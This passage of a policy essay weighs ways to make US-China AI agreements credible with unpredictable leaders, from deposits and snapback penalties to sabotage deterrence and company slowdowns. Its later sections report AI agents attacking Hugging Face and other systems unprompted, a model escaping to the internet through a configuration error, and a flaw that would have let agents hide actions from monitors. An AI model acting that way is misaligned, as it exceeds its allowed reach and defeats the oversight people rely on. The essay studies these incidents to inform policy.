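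The test so far leaves out the harm to a government that is still holding back when its partner quits. If that harm is L, the condition becomes *dq*(T − P) ≥ (T − R) + *d*(1 − *q*)L. The original deal with the steady leader survives as long as L is below about 14, while the smaller-step deal with the volatile leader fails once L exceeds about 1.4. A compute pause could easily fail this test, because the side still pausing when its partner quits might never catch up. A well-designed deal with an erratic leader therefore has to limit what the partner loses in a sudden exit as well as what either side can gain by cheating.

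### Small reciprocal steps

The United States and the Soviet Union took large reciprocal steps to reduce their nuclear arms in the autumn of 1991 without a treaty. In August, hardliners had tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and George H. W. Bush worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and invited Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year, but Boris Yeltsin renewed the pledges for Russia in January 1992.

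These promises survived a change of leader and of state partly because neither side risked much if the other stopped complying. Each still had thousands of long-range warheads and would not have been defenceless. Both also wanted the weapons out of a disintegrating country. The main weakness was the lack of inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its promises.

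The US-China incident channel on AI could be such a step, since either side could lose it without falling behind. Each later step should be worth having even if the next never comes. But this approach is slow. Ten steps at six-month intervals would take five years. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time, and the early steps would do almost nothing to limit it.

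### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment fixes in advance what a party will do if a stated condition occurs. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Before the deadline, Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter and Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt in West Germany, but the first missiles still arrived on time. The Soviet negotiators walked out but later returned, and the INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated the missiles on both sides.

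AI companies already make promises in this form. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. The company slowed development while it strengthened its safeguards. On 30 November, its leaders proposed a general rule that companies must show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as an elaborate way of saying that "there are no limits."

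Downes has a point, because a threshold doesn't restrain a company that decides for itself when it has done enough to cross it. Two governments would have the same problem. They could agree that if a model passed a set test for designing biological weapons, neither would train a larger one until certain safeguards were in place. Such a rule would suit a deliberately unpredictable leader, since he could stay vague about everything else, but he could also deny that his country's model had passed. The governments would need a third party to run the test, or at least a test that both could repeat.

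The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, has a larger conditional plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. A government that pauses first gives up progress in AI, which makes its offer more believable than a speech would. But the plan depends on someone judging patiently whether the talks have failed, and Beijing would know that an impulsive leader might decide they had after one bad meeting.

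### Deposits and shared custody

A deposit gives a government something to lose immediately if it cheats. For a steady government, this lowers T by the value of the deposit. In the example with the volatile leader, where *dq* is 0.45, a deposit of 0.4 is enough to make the steady side cooperate. If the deposit goes to the injured party, it also makes up for part of L.

Iran and the United States used a deposit in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations and Iran was about to release 52 American hostages. An initial $1 billion of Iran's frozen money went into an account at a Dutch bank, and a tribunal in The Hague paid successful American claimants from it. The claimants eventually received more than $2 billion without having to trust Ayatollah Khomeini. Iran had promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but it stopped in the 1990s, and the tribunal had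 no power to enforce its ruling that Iran should resume.

Handing over dangerous material constrains even a leader who wouldn't be deterred by losing money, because he can't use what he no longer has. In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the nuclear deal and kept no more than 300 kilograms. When the deal later broke down, Iran had to rebuild its stockpile from that low level. Storing AI chips abroad would similarly delay a leader who decided to break an AI agreement.

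Under shared custody, the equipment stays in one party's country, but operating it requires both parties. Britain hosted sixty American Thor nuclear missiles from 1958 to 1963, and launching one required a British and an American officer, each with a separate key. Those countries were allies, and between rivals the arrangement would delay a breakout only until one side's engineers defeated the other's lock.

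All these arrangements require trust in whoever holds the deposit, since the holder may keep it. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. They were responding to a war of aggression, but Chinese officials have presumably concluded that assets in Western hands are safe only while relations are tolerable. China would probably want any deposit held in a third country, and so might the United States. Chips also lose value as newer ones appear, so the parties would have to keep adding to the deposit. Iran refused to do this with its account.

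### Automatic penalties

A threat to retaliate is more believable when nobody has to decide to carry it out. The best-known example is the "snapback" clause that the UN Security Council adopted with the Iran nuclear deal in 2015. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach by Iran. The Council's old sanctions would then return unless it passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because Russia and China could not block the sanctions, but the United States, Britain or France could each veto a resolution to keep them lifted.

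Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the clause would have expired.

The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, but it didn't bring Iran back within the deal's limits. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June, and Iran had already restricted its cooperation with inspectors. Russia and China refused to recognise the returned sanctions. The clause could not guarantee a penalty heavy enough to make Iran comply, although it did make a penalty certain, and by then Iran had few benefits from the deal left to lose.

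The clause also applied only to Iran. When Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, his withdrawal triggered no sanctions or tariffs against the United States, and Iran's only remedy was to stop complying. In August 2020 his government tried to use the snapback despite having left. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected, and the Council took no action. A one-sided clause in an AI agreement would leave the side it binds just as exposed. A loosely written clause would let an erratic leader invoke it whenever he wanted a dispute.

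A clause between the United States and China would have to penalise whichever country left the agreement. Each could write tariffs or export controls into law in advance and suspend them while the agreement lasted. This is easier in the United States, where Congress could require a vote to keep the penalties suspended. In China, Xi could cancel any supposedly automatic measure he disliked. That may matter less than it seems, since China has retaliated readily in past trade disputes.

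### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also threaten to wreck a rival's dangerous project instead of relying on promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, others would spy on the project, then interfere with it covertly, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. The paper argues that the great powers are already close to this situation because data centres are so vulnerable. It recommends that governments make the situation more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

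The threat of sabotage has an advantage over the other designs because it doesn't depend on the rival's leader keeping his word. It can therefore restrain a leader who has unusual goals but weighs consequences. Sabotage also has a precedent in Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, around 2009 and 2010. However, Iran replaced them within months, and a rival with spare chips and copies of its models might recover even faster.

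Deterrence by sabotage is much more dangerous when one of the leaders is impulsive. Data centres fail for ordinary reasons, and a suspicious leader may mistake a software fault for an attack. Suppose that a country's large data centres have twenty unexplained failures a year, and that its leader wrongly blames one in fifty on sabotage. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 33 percent in a year and 80 percent in four years. The numbers are invented, but when failures are common, even a low rate of misreading makes a false alarm likely over time.

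An erratic leader may also carry out the threat too readily. He could attack an ordinary training run after losing a tariff dispute, or because an earlier attack drew no retaliation. The threat deters a rival only if the rival expects to be left alone while it stays below the threshold for attack, and an erratic leader's assurance of that is hard to believe. A rival that expects sabotage whatever it does has reason to hide its data centres and move faster.

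### Technical institutes and the Paris Call

Officials and scientists can sometimes keep working together while their leaders quarrel. In February 1992 the directors of two American nuclear weapons laboratories visited their counterparts in closed Russian cities. Over the next two decades, their staffs worked together to secure nuclear material against theft. This work continued through many ordinary disputes, under four American presidents and three Russian ones, but Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after it had annexed Crimea and the United States had imposed sanctions.

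Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. The institutes of the United States, Britain, Japan and others have had a network since 2024, but China is not a member. An engineer who has spent a year comparing test results with a foreign colleague can tell a real warning from a political one, which would help in a crisis. However, these institutes are small, and a president can close one or forbid its staff to travel.

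The Paris Call gives these links some political support. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan, Canada and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The initial list of signatories, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. The declaration is still open to others, but neither the United States nor China has signed.

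The signers promised to develop a common way of evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results. The companies said they would build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. Policymakers promised whistleblowers confidential channels. In weaker passages, the companies say they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signers say they will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

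The declaration gives American companies a promise that doesn't depend on who is president, though it can't replace an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Some signers could also do more than the text requires. The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chip-making machines, and Japan controls exports of other essential equipment. If they made those exports depend on safety rules, both superpowers would have to take notice. The declaration doesn't commit them to this, and each would risk American or Chinese retaliation.

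### Did the company slowdowns last?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a credible pause in AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. A frightening accident in July brought the companies closer together, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that on 12 September the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

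Anthropic and OpenAI meant different things by slowing down. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training." Anthropic's one definite promise was to give such evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that month, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet.

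OpenAI's pause lasted less than a month. The company tightened its security, had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had also paused training in August, so at least some of that training must have restarted before the September incident. OpenAI didn't break a promise by resuming, because it had stopped to repair its defences. But a pause that ends when the company judges its own repairs sufficient is much weaker than a cap.

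Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators, who had started work by the end of November, and then went further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described this as a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones.

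The mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day offer inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, in which case six 14-day waits would add only twelve weeks. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

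### What holds companies to their word?

No law required either company to slow down, and none prevents it from speeding up again. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

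Companies face the same dilemma as governments. Each would be safer if all slowed down, but one that slows down alone may lose customers and engineers to the rest. Amodei thinks a company can also gain by being careful, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the employers they turned down, and those employers then become more interested in the practice. This incentive may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to sustain a delay that makes a company lose its lead.

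Outside evaluators can reveal a broken promise. In a pilot review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Reuters reported that OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed the weaknesses in its working safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. A company that hosts evaluators by choice can restrict what they see or ask them to leave.

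Courts can penalize a careless company if the people it harms sue, and Amodei wants any new AI law to preserve their right to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but argues that liability alone is not enough, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Regulators can also act against firms that deceive customers about safety, but the president can now dismiss federal regulators at will.

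A company slowdown can outlast a president's change of mood because he doesn't have to approve it, though he could still undermine it by offering contracts to a faster rival. Companies in one country also can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, since antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, which would make them depend on the leader again. No Chinese company appears on the Paris list. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the companies' restraint would eventually need an international agreement.

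### Matching the design to the leader

A partner should choose an arrangement based on why the leader is hard to predict. For instance, raising the penalty for leaving the agreement helps if the leader weighs consequences, but only physical limits and small stakes help if the leader doesn't.

| Design | Volatility it addresses best | Main cost or danger | Does it exist for AI in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
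| Small reciprocal steps | Impulse and changes of leader, by limiting the loss | Too slow to limit fast progress | Barely: an incident channel without public thresholds |
| If-then commitments | Deliberate unpredictability | Disputes over whether the condition has occurred | In company policies, not between governments |
| Money deposits | Calculated reversals | The holder may keep the money | No |
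| Chips abroad or in shared custody | Impulse, by delaying a breakout | Lost use of chips, risk of seizure | No |
| Automatic penalties | Calculated reversals and changes of leader | False accusations, penalties too light to matter | No |
| Threatened sabotage | Stable but unusual goals | War through misreading or overuse | The means exist, but no agreed limits on using them |
| Links between institutes | Everyday quarrels between leaders | Either leader can cut them off | Among a group of countries that excludes China |
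| Paris Call | Policy swings in Washington, for the companies that signed | Vague duties, no penalties | Yes, without the United States or China |
| Company slowdowns | Policy swings in Washington | Lost ground to faster rivals | Partly: OpenAI has resumed training, and Anthropic's delay runs to at least January |
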